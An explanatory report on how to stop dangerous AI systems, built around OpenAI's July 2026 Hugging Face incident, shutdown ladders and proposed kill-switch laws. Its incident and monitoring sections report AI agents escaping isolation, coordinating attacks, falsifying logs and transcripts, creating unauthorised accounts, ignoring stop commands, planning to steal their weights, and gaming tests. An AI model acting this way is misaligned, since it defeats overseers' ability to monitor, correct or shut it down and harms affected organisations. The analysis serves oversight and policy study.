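A sceptic can make a strong case that regulation won't stop determined actors, who are by definition the most willing to break rules. A strict law may hold back careful companies and let reckless ones, or countries beyond the law's reach, take the lead. The Soviet Union broke its treaty for two decades, and Khan's punishment was mild. An attacker may need only one unprotected model, so rules that cover nine developers out of ten may fail completely.

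AI also advances faster than legislatures act. Some people think AI could be training its own successors, without human help, as early as summer 2027. On the timetable above, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect about a year after that. Some in the AI safety community have given up on policy for this reason, according to Hashim and colleagues, who think this is premature. The bill gives some support to their view, since the delay would not apply to its emergency powers.

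No rule will stop everyone, but most rules only need to reduce the number of people who can do serious harm. In the earlier illustration, a thousand willing people, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, together created a 63% chance of at least one within a year. If regulation prevented nine in ten of them from getting the means, the chance would fall to about 10%.

Bostrom's method allows for uncertainty about how many attackers it takes to cause a catastrophe. By that method, a tenfold cut in the number of attackers prevents disaster in only about a sixth to a third of cases, compared with the 5% to 10% he gets from halving the number. This suggests that governments should put most effort into rules that shrink the group drastically, such as controls on a scarce material, while the group is still small.

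Delaying attackers helps only if defenders use the time. Suppose attackers will eventually get an AI that can exploit a common weakness in hospital computers, and hospitals fix a tenth of the remaining vulnerable computers each month. A six-month delay would let hospitals fix almost half of the computers that were vulnerable at the start. If they fixed none, all of those computers would still be vulnerable when the attackers got the AI.

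The hardest objection to answer is that a rule binding only the most careful developer could make things worse by handing its customers to a less careful one. This is mainly an objection to rules that cover too few developers. SB 53 and the EU's duties apply to every large developer that meets the same threshold, so a company that obeys them loses little ground to its competitors in those markets. They have no such effect on a foreign government's own project, where the realistic aims are to slow the work and detect it early.

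## Stopping a system that is already running

Laws and export controls are mostly useful before a dangerous system exists. Once a system is running and doing harm, somebody has to stop it, and there may be no obvious way to shut it down.

A frontier model usually runs as many copies on servers in several data centres. Turning off one server leaves the others running, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it. An agent has even more parts. The freight company's route planner, for example, might depend on a model hosted by the model's developer, software in the freight company's own cloud account, and accounts that the agent has opened with other suppliers, so nobody could switch it all off alone.

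"Switching off" can also mean several things. In *Just switch it off*, Dahlgren uses the phrase to mean deleting a model's weights so that nobody can deploy it again. A kill switch may do much less, such as revoking one account. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) compare kill switches to the emergency shutdown systems at refineries and chemical plants. But some AI agents, unlike a chemical reaction, may be able to avoid a shutdown by moving to other computers.

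### Six ways to stop it

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper about the United States, gives the fullest account of the options. It covers loss of control rather than misuse, because a misused system still has an owner whom the authorities can order to act. The paper arranges the possible responses in escalating steps, with cutting the power last because it is the most costly and least precise.

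| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or the company using the system | The AI conceals what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from the network voluntarily, or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts or keys that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
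| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the owner of a shared data centre | Many private companies must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| 6 | Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

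Everything else depends on monitoring, because people won't stop a system they think is working properly. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. According to Axios, half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. Agents may also tamper with the records that people check. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, studied the agents that broke into Hugging Face and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, although only on a small scale.

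Revoking an agent's credentials, which means cancelling the passwords, keys and accounts it uses, is more reliable than telling it to stop. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes how an agent belonging to Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave as intended, started a mass deletion of her emails. She told it several times to stop, but it carried on until she cut it off herself. The software company MuleSoft now sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs, and can halt anything from a single request to a whole company's account. MuleSoft says an agent cannot evade it, but no such product can block an account that nobody has found. After the July incident, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

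A developer can shut down a model completely only if it hosts every copy. It can no longer do so once someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, as Moonshot did.

The company that runs the building can still switch off the machines. It may hesitate because it would lose a customer and might face a lawsuit, or its night manager might not answer the phone. A court order could force the company to act, but getting one takes time. Cutting the building's network connections from outside doesn't require the company's help, but the system would keep running and could resume its work if anyone missed a cable.

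Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why an emergency could escalate to cutting the power. The developer may be unwilling to act because of the commercial or legal consequences. It may be unable to act because the system is operating on its own. The system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people may take too long to agree that they have lost control.

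Only the first of these is clearly a deliberate choice, but a single capable AI could cause all four. It might persuade an executive that the evidence is weak, threaten an engineer, and feed false data to everyone else. This affects any estimate of how often the ladder would fail. If the four problems were independent and each had a 10% chance of occurring, they would all occur together once in 10,000 emergencies. If a single hostile system could produce them all, the chance would depend mostly on how often people faced such a system.

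### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut-off would be most useful in a moderate emergency. In one that threatened civilisation, officials might ignore the law anyway. In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it as an agent on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments it describes as consulting fees. The firm doesn't notice because the agent gives it false logs. The original developer can't intervene because its licence governs what the firm may build but gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines.

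Even then, American officials could not lawfully cut the power quickly. The paper identifies five obstacles, including finding the hardware, the site's backup power, and several uncertainties about the law and which institution would act.

The hardware is hard to find because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Analysts can spot the huge sites where companies train frontier models, but a copy of one could run in a much smaller building that attracts no attention.

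Backup power is a more basic problem, because data centres have generators so that they can keep working without the grid. In summer 2025 a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, and the data centres it supplied ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*. Grid operators now rely on this ability. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department let a large grid operator switch data centres to their own generators to prevent blackouts, Spotlight PA (2026) reported. An official who cut the grid supply to stop an agent would likewise be switching the data centre to its generators. These would eventually run out of fuel if nobody delivered more, but an agent might need only a few hours to do its damage.

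Cutting power to a data centre would also affect its other customers, and perhaps nearby homes on the same supply. It would achieve little against an agent that could move to other computers before officials detected it and ordered the cut. Colgan and colleagues call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop", which seems right. Someone preparing for an emergency would do better to find out who controls the agent's accounts and servers, and how to reach those people at night.

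CNAS proposed a different kind of switch in 2024. AI chips would need a valid licence to operate, so an authority could stop them by letting the licence lapse, even if generators kept them powered. But the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build this mechanism into all such chips, and engineers would have to make it hard to bypass. Whoever issued the licences could also switch off other people's computers, which could help someone trying to seize control of a country.

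### Choosing the narrowest stop that works

While the Brown ladder starts with the mildest response, Feldgoise and colleagues at the research centre CSET start with the incident and look for a response that fits it. They distinguish "levels" at which someone could intervene, from chips and buildings to networks and software. Each level has one or more owners, not necessarily the developer, who can carry out an order.

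An intervention at any level can be narrow or broad. Someone might block a single network address or disconnect many, and might switch off one chip in a data centre or the whole building. Broad interventions usually cause more disruption, so an official who can only cut power to the whole building may have to choose between shutting down more than necessary and not intervening.

Before ordering a shutdown, officials would need to answer four questions:

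- Where is the incident coming from?
- What is the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that would stop it?
- Who controls that action, and how can officials contact them?
- How will anyone check that it worked?

Stopping a criminal who uses a commercial chatbot may be simple, because the developer can block his access without disrupting other customers. Stopping the freight company's agent would take more work. The cloud suppliers would have to find and close the accounts it had opened, and at the same time the freight company would have to revoke the agent's keys and the model's developer would have to refuse its requests. If one supplier acted a day before the others, the agent might have time to open new accounts elsewhere.

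Finding the least disruptive action takes time. Suppose investigators need six hours to work out which of 200 accounts an agent is using. If suspending all 200 would only delay some paperwork, they should probably do so immediately and restore the others later. But if the accounts belong to hospitals, suspending them all could kill people. The best first step depends on how much harm a temporary stop would do and whether anyone has arranged to keep essential services running without the AI.

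### Why people leave it running

The people who could stop a system often have reasons to wait. Dahlgren lists lost profit, bad publicity, losing customers to competitors and falling behind in an international race. These are much the same pressures that lead companies to release a dangerous model. They may be stronger once the model is on sale, because the company then has revenue to lose.

Users may object too. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Many customers protested, including some who had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The episode shows that a company may quickly reverse a withdrawal when enough customers complain. But OpenAI had not withdrawn GPT-4o in an emergency, and customers might not defend a model they knew to be dangerous.

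Dependence on a system is probably a bigger obstacle to stopping it than attachment to it. If two thousand lorries or forty ambulance services can't operate without a system, the person who stops it causes immediate, visible harm to prevent a disaster that may never come. Dahlgren expects that switching off AI more broadly would eventually mean switching off parts of society. Dependence also tends to grow while people wait, so a shutdown that would have been annoying in March may be dangerous by December.

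Managers and duty officers have personal reasons to fear a false alarm. If an officer stops a system and investigators find nothing wrong, everyone can see what the company lost, but if she prevents a disaster, she may never be able to prove it. She therefore has a reason to wait for better evidence even when acting sooner would be better for her employer.

*Can we just pull the plug?* (If Anyone Builds It), a companion to a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, argues that companies have found a reason to dismiss each warning sign so far. When models in tests planned to steal their own weights, for example, companies replied that the models were too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. These replies may have been correct, since a model that fails to escape from an artificial test is not an emergency. But a company that never says in advance what evidence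 would make it stop can keep giving such replies as its models become more capable.

A good off switch also doesn't help if people notice the danger too late. *Can't we just unplug it?* suggests that when AI systems gain power very quickly, faster ways to shut them down may be only "a minor palliative", and that the main protection is to anticipate the danger and build cautiously.

### When an alarm justifies stopping

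A simple calculation can help to decide how much evidence is enough. Let p be the probability of disaster if the system keeps running, L the loss that stopping it would avert, and C the cost of stopping. On average, stopping is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If stopping costs $50 million and would avert a loss of $10 billion, it is worth doing whenever the chance of that loss is above 0.5%. A manager should therefore stop the system even if she is 99% sure that nothing is wrong.

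Now suppose that 0.1% of runs are dangerous. Without further evidence, the risk is below the threshold and the system should keep running. The company has a monitor that raises an alarm in 95% of dangerous runs and 1% of safe ones. The expected results for 100,000 runs are as follows.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
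| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,094 alarms, 95 are real, so an alarm means a 9% chance of real trouble. That is more than 17 times the threshold, so the manager should stop the system even though about nine alarms in ten are false. In a thousand runs, a company that stopped after every alarm would spend about $550 million on stoppages and avoid an expected loss of $9.5 billion.

The policy is clearly worth its cost, but it may not feel that way to the people carrying it out. There is a 40% chance that a responder's first ten alarms will all be false. After ten expensive and unnecessary stoppages, she may start looking for reasons to ignore the eleventh alarm. Similarly, hospital staff who hear constant false alarms from bedside monitors begin to respond more slowly, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

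Reducing false alarms would help more than catching a few extra dangers. If the monitor's false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, almost half of all alarms would be real. Raising its detection rate from 95% to 99% would barely change that share. A detection rate of 95% may also be optimistic, since Anthropic's monitoring missed half of its simulated attacks. If the detection rate were 50% and the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, an alarm would still mean a 5% chance of real trouble, enough to justify stopping. But the company would get no warning in half of the dangerous cases.

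Making a stop cheaper has a similar benefit. If pausing a system for an hour cost $1 million and would avert the same loss, the threshold would fall to 0.01%, and people could act on much weaker evidence. But if half of the damage is already done, stopping averts only $5 billion and the threshold doubles to 1%.

The calculation also shows why a company might ignore an alarm that society would want it to act on. Suppose lawsuits and lost business would make the company pay only $500 million of the $10 billion loss. Its own threshold would be 10%, slightly higher than the 9% chance of danger after an alarm, so a company that cared only about money would leave the system running. Making developers liable for more of the harm would lower this threshold.

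These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true base rate for a new kind of system. The calculation also treats money as the only measure of harm. But it is still useful when potential losses are very large. If the potential loss were $100 billion, the threshold would be 0.05%, below the 0.1% chance that any given run is dangerous, so the company should not run the system without a monitor. With a monitor, a run that raised no alarm would have a 0.005% chance of being dangerous and could continue.

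### How OpenAI responded in July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in tested whether people would stop a system they had the power to stop. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, and had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

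| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July problems did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
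| 5 July | An internal service had failed, and responders found signs that somebody had taken control of it | They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new warning reported | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
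| 20 July | Evidence linked its agents to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |
| 21 July | The two companies' findings matched | OpenAI announced its involvement |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI's first effective response came six days after the attack had ended. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but METR does not know why they ended. The alert on 19 July concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's own network. If the agents had not been active there, OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover what they had done.

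The usual reasons for leaving a system running hardly applied on 27 June. This was an internal test with no paying customers and nobody dependent on it, so stopping it should have caused little disruption. The on-call staff investigated an alarm and correctly identified its source, but they let the test continue. Stopping that run alone would not have prevented the attack, which came from runs that started in July. But a closer look at what the agents were doing might have led OpenAI to fix the problem before then.

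The information was also scattered. One team had seen the message board in May, and the responders saw it in June, but the people in charge on 5 July did not understand its importance. They treated the failure as a security breach in one service, repaired the service and restarted the tests two days later. By 8 July, agents had regained access to the internet and built a new message board.

The decision on 27 June looks more like a mistake than a deliberate choice to accept serious harm, because nothing OpenAI has published shows that the on-call staff recognised the danger. That conclusion depends on OpenAI's own account, since METR's investigation did not cover the company's response, and OpenAI now has to defend itself against California's claim that the attack was foreseeable. Still, OpenAI admits that some early signals should have led it to act sooner, and this admission is fairly credible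 because it could hurt the company in court.

Shutting everything down also took days. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family had stopped, and on 25 July they halted all training and use of the main model. On 29 July they found and shut down another saved version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI owned these computers and had a whole company working on the problem, yet it missed this version for six days after the 23 July report. This is why CSET's question about checking that an intervention worked matters.

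### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's monitoring software reads a model's actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces as it works. The software should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

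Under the new rule, the on-call staff would need a reason to let the test continue, whereas in June they seem to have needed a reason to stop it. This is a sensible default when a pause does little harm and most alarms are false, because nobody has to prove that a disaster is coming. It also gives a nervous responder some protection, since she can say she followed the rule.

The two 30-minute periods could together take an hour. That would probably have been fast enough in July, when about eleven hours passed between an agent first obtaining confidential data from Hugging Face's systems and an agent first running commands on them. But an hour would be far too slow against something as quick as the Binance theft.

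For faster incidents, OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if nobody responds to an alert, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. The system would then stop even if the duty officer froze at two in the morning. Automatic shutdown suits an internal test better than a service that hospitals depend on, where a false alarm could kill patients and an attacker might set one off deliberately.

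The rule also depends on what counts as a false alarm. On 27 June the responders knew which test had caused the suspicious activity, and someone in a hurry could accept that explanation as proof that the alert was false. The rule would be stronger if OpenAI required responders to show either that the activity did not happen or that somebody had authorised it.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It had the monitoring software in July but was not using it on these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitor would handle a different one. Fortune (2026) also notes that a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the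 company has designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their chain of thought.

Outsiders can't yet tell how strictly OpenAI follows the rule. "Expected to pause" leaves room for exceptions, and the company decides which alerts are severe enough. Outsiders could judge this better if OpenAI published how many severe alerts it receives, how many lead to a pause, and how often responders miss the deadline. The rule may be working well if nine alerts in ten are false but staff almost never pause anything for long, though if they clear every alert within five minutes, they may have stopped investigating them.

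Restarting needs its own rule, and OpenAI has promised to make clearer who can approve it. In the earlier example, an alarm raised the chance of danger to 9%. If a second, independent check of the same quality then found nothing, the chance would fall to 0.48%, barely below the 0.5% threshold for stopping. A check that relied on the same falsified logs would not be independent, and the system should stay off until someone found another way to check it.

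## Who may order a shutdown

In July 2026 OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart its agents. If a developer refused to stop a dangerous system, American officials would have no clear legal power to force a shutdown. Lawmakers in Washington, California and Britain have proposed creating such a power.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is a federal bill that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer other people access to an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The company and its affiliates would also need to have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. The company need not have trained the model, so the bill could cover a large software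 firm that builds products on another developer's model. The bill would exempt anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year.

A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from processing requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, switching off one of its abilities, or moving a service that depends on the model to an older version.

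The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order, acting through the head of CISA. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. An order would be lawful only after one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
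- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from the mechanisms for monitoring it or shutting it down.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The wording on sabotage does not specify who must be responsible, so it could cover a manager who blocks a shutdown as well as a model that resists one.

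None of these incidents counts if it happens during structured testing. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), a press release, presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test at the time. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents reached another company's computers. OpenAI could argue that it was still under way, and officials would have to decide who was right during an emergency. The bill's text is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, which may explain why it doesn't clearly cover this kind of incident.

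A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it. OpenAI made the link on 20 July, so it could have waited until 4 August to tell the government. Emergency powers are of little use if the official who holds them learns of the emergency two weeks late.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed, which CISA would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The request would not suspend the order. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

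Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. If a model brought in more than about 15% of that, the company could lose less by paying the maximum penalty than by switching the model off. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would be much harder to treat as a business expense.

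The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters wanted companies to keep a guaranteed ability to shut their systems down, but a voter could want that without trusting an official to use it.

### California and Britain

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that included a kill switch for AI models, but he has since revived the idea. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he ordered state agencies on 18 September 2026 to develop new AI safety rules. He also asked a group of experts to explore how companies and the state could make sure dangerous models can be shut down before they cause more harm.

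The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature would have to enact the recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January. His elected successor has said he will work with legislators from that month to carry them out, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for risk managers.

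In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding shutdown powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The campaign group ControlAI worked on the proposal with him (*UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*) and also supports the American bill. More than ten MPs from several parties backed the amendment. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026) would allow regulations that give the Secretary of State, a senior minister, the power to shut down data centres or AI systems running in them. It covers harm that people cause with an AI system as well as harm from a system acting on its own.

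Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. They could not restart after a shutdown until they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Colgan and colleagues complain that American proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. Sobel's amendment does more to address this, but it leaves the details to later regulations.

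| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed incident has occurred | An "emergency", which the announcement does not define | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped compromise important computer systems and that this poses a catastrophic risk |
| Authority | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | The state, with no official named | Secretary of State |
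| Speed | No waiting period once the Secretary has determined that an incident occurred | Immediate, so presumably before any court review | No waiting period; the minister reports to Parliament within seven days |
| Appeal | To the Secretary, then to a federal appeals court | None described in the announcement | To the High Court if officials close premises or switch off systems themselves; the court may order compensation |

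The British government had not endorsed Sobel's amendment when A-Team Insight described it in *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds*. In September, Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, was still pressing for similar powers in the House of Lords. He called them a "vital safety net" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*).

On 19 October the government put forward its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as finding out how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing repeats. The government seems to have preferred powers to inspect and test AI systems over a power to switch them off.

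### Unclear triggers

The main objection to all such powers is that supporters have not settled how the powers would work. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still "dangerously unclear" who would give the order, what it would switch off and what would justify it.

All of these criticisms apply to California's announcement, which names no official, does not explain how much the state could shut down, and leaves "emergency" undefined. The Bureau of AI article adds that both California's "emergency" and the federal SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" require judgement and give officials nothing to measure. Whoever held the power would have to interpret these terms under pressure.

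The AI Kill Switch Act is much clearer about who gives the order and what a company might have to do. Its triggers are broader than they look, since three of the four require no harm. For example, a model can meet one by hiding an action from monitoring or by pursuing a goal that nobody intended. A coding agent arguably does both if it deletes a test it cannot pass and then reports success. An official who wanted to act against a large developer could probably find such an incident most weeks. The response would have to be proportionate, but a court might not rule on that until weeks later.

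The Act can also be too strict. If CISA learned that criminals had found a way to make a model attack power stations, the Secretary might have to wait until an attack had killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage, unless the model had also deceived its monitors or escaped control. Sobel's test of reasonable grounds to believe a catastrophe is likely would let a minister act sooner, but it relies more on the minister's honesty.

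### A government hand on the switch

Millions of people use AI models to write, study and follow the news, so an official who can shut a model down can also make it harder for people to speak and learn. Governments have used such power over the internet. In January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect, and almost the whole country was offline for about five days.

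Secrecy makes such power harder to challenge. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress after each order, but freedom of information laws would not cover the confidential information that companies submit. Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that British ministers proposed powers in August to order companies in critical sectors to disable a supplier's products. The orders could be made in secret, with no duty to send the supplier a copy.

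Supporters of a shutdown law reply that a government without a proper procedure will improvise one. They can point to the US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the latter released three days earlier. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

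The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on export rules that let it impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. Officials had used such letters to block sales of chips to China but never to control access to an AI model.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way round Fable's safeguards that made a cyberweapon usable. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other companies' models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models.

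This is good evidence that officials will act without a suitable law if they are worried enough. A written procedure could at least have required them to explain their standard and apply it to every company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued earlier that month that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, provided the law guarded against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

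The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have prevented the June order, though. A tester's discovery that safeguards are weak is not clearly one of the four incidents, and nothing in the bill stops officials from using export law instead, which they will be tempted to do because it has fewer conditions. Congress could prevent this by making the new procedure the only lawful way for officials to order a shutdown.

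### How a kill switch could do harm

An official could use the power against a company that has criticised the government or competes with the government's friends. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the president can dismiss the Secretary and both officials who must be consulted, so consultation would do little to restrain a president who wanted to punish a company. Anthropic had reason to suspect such a motive in June, because it was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

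A competitor could also supply the evidence. Amazon, reportedly the partner that flagged the problem with Fable, had invested in Anthropic and so had a reason to want it to do well. The next report might come from a company that expects to win Anthropic's customers.

An attacker could try to take over the shutdown mechanism. The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that compulsory kill switches for AI agents would endanger critical infrastructure. In 1993, the US government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in way for officials to read messages. A researcher soon found a flaw in it, and the government abandoned the scheme within a few years. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further, as its title suggests.

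These warnings seem too strong for Lieu and Moran's bill. The Clipper chip gave the government its own way to read people's messages, while the bill leaves the controls with the company and lets the Secretary order the company to use them. Any company that hosts a model can already stop serving it, so an attacker who took over its systems could do that today. The warnings would be much more convincing if regulators later demanded a direct connection that let an official switch off several companies' models at once.

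Attackers could still exploit the company's duty to obey. They might forge an order, which is one reason Sobel's amendment includes a secure line. They could also provoke a real order. For example, a hostile government might trick a model into hiding its actions from its monitors, then make sure officials found out, hoping they would shut down a service that ambulance dispatchers rely on.

A government can also cut off foreigners who had no say in the decision. The June order targeted foreign nationals, and a hospital in Leeds that relied on either model would have lost it overnight. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. British ministers could gain every power that Sobel and Clement-Jones proposed and still be unable to keep a foreign model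 running. Kelly similarly reports that a kill switch solves only half of the national security problem and that British firms need to rely less on foreign technology.

### What each safeguard costs

A law can limit abuse by listing in advance the conditions that would justify a shutdown order, but officials then need time to establish that those conditions have been met. If the law requires $100 million in damage, for example, nobody will know on the first night of an attack on a hospital network whether the losses will reach that amount, and adding them up could take weeks. A trigger that officials can observe directly, such as an AI agent using computers without authorisation, is quicker to establish but easier to invoke for a bad reason.

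Requiring two officials to sign a shutdown order makes an improper order less likely, but it also means both must be reachable before any order can be given. Suppose each official has an 80% chance of being reachable within an hour and a 10% chance of agreeing to an improper order, and that these chances are independent.

| Who must sign | Chance that enough officials are reachable within an hour | Chance that enough would agree to an improper order |
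|---|---|---|
| One named official | 80% | 10% |
| Two named officials | 64% | 1% |
| Any two of five officials | 99% | 8% |

A pool of five removes almost all of the delay but also most of the protection. The figures are invented, and a president who had appointed all five would have better odds than 8%. Two named officials, each with one deputy who can sign only if the official is unreachable, would be a reasonable compromise, especially if the president could not dismiss one of the two officials.

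An order could also expire automatically, so that officials must justify keeping a system off. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such limit. Expiry doesn't delay the first shutdown, but it can end a necessary one too early. In July OpenAI found another version of its model still running six days after staff had reported that all work with that model's family had stopped. A 72-hour order issued on the day of that report would have expired three days before the discovery. Officials would have had to prepare a renewal while they were still looking for copies.

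Review by a judge causes the most delay if it must come before the shutdown. Even a judge who ruled within three hours would be far too slow for an attack that takes minutes, as the Binance theft did. If the review comes afterwards, the company loses revenue while it waits. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that used its full 48 hours to appeal could wait seven days for the Secretary's answer. The company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose up to about $960 million in that time if all its products depended on the model. The bill offers no compensation for a mistaken order, whereas Sobel's amendment lets the High Court award it. A hearing on the second day would also occupy some of the technical experts who were still dealing with the emergency.

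A law could reduce these problems by requiring more approval for a long shutdown than for a short pause. For example, one official could pause a system for 24 hours on reasonable suspicion, but anything longer would require a second official and a judge. The law would have to forbid the official from ordering consecutive pauses. Even then, an official acting in bad faith could take a critic's system offline for a day, which might be enough to affect an election if it happened the day before the vote.

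### Whom an order does not reach

A government can enforce a shutdown order only against people it can punish. The AI Kill Switch Act would let CISA investigate abroad where other laws allow it, but a Chinese developer with no American business could ignore a US shutdown order. Similarly, if a British minister closed every data centre in the UK, a model hosted in Virginia could still run.

Britain's October amendment is meant to extend further, to foreign developers. According to Smith, once a British energy company or data centre used a foreign developer's technology, the government could inspect the developer, require it to test its models, and impose sanctions if it refused. Such powers work best on developers that want British customers, but those developers can also decide to stay out of the British market. Smith cites GovAI research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of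 model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

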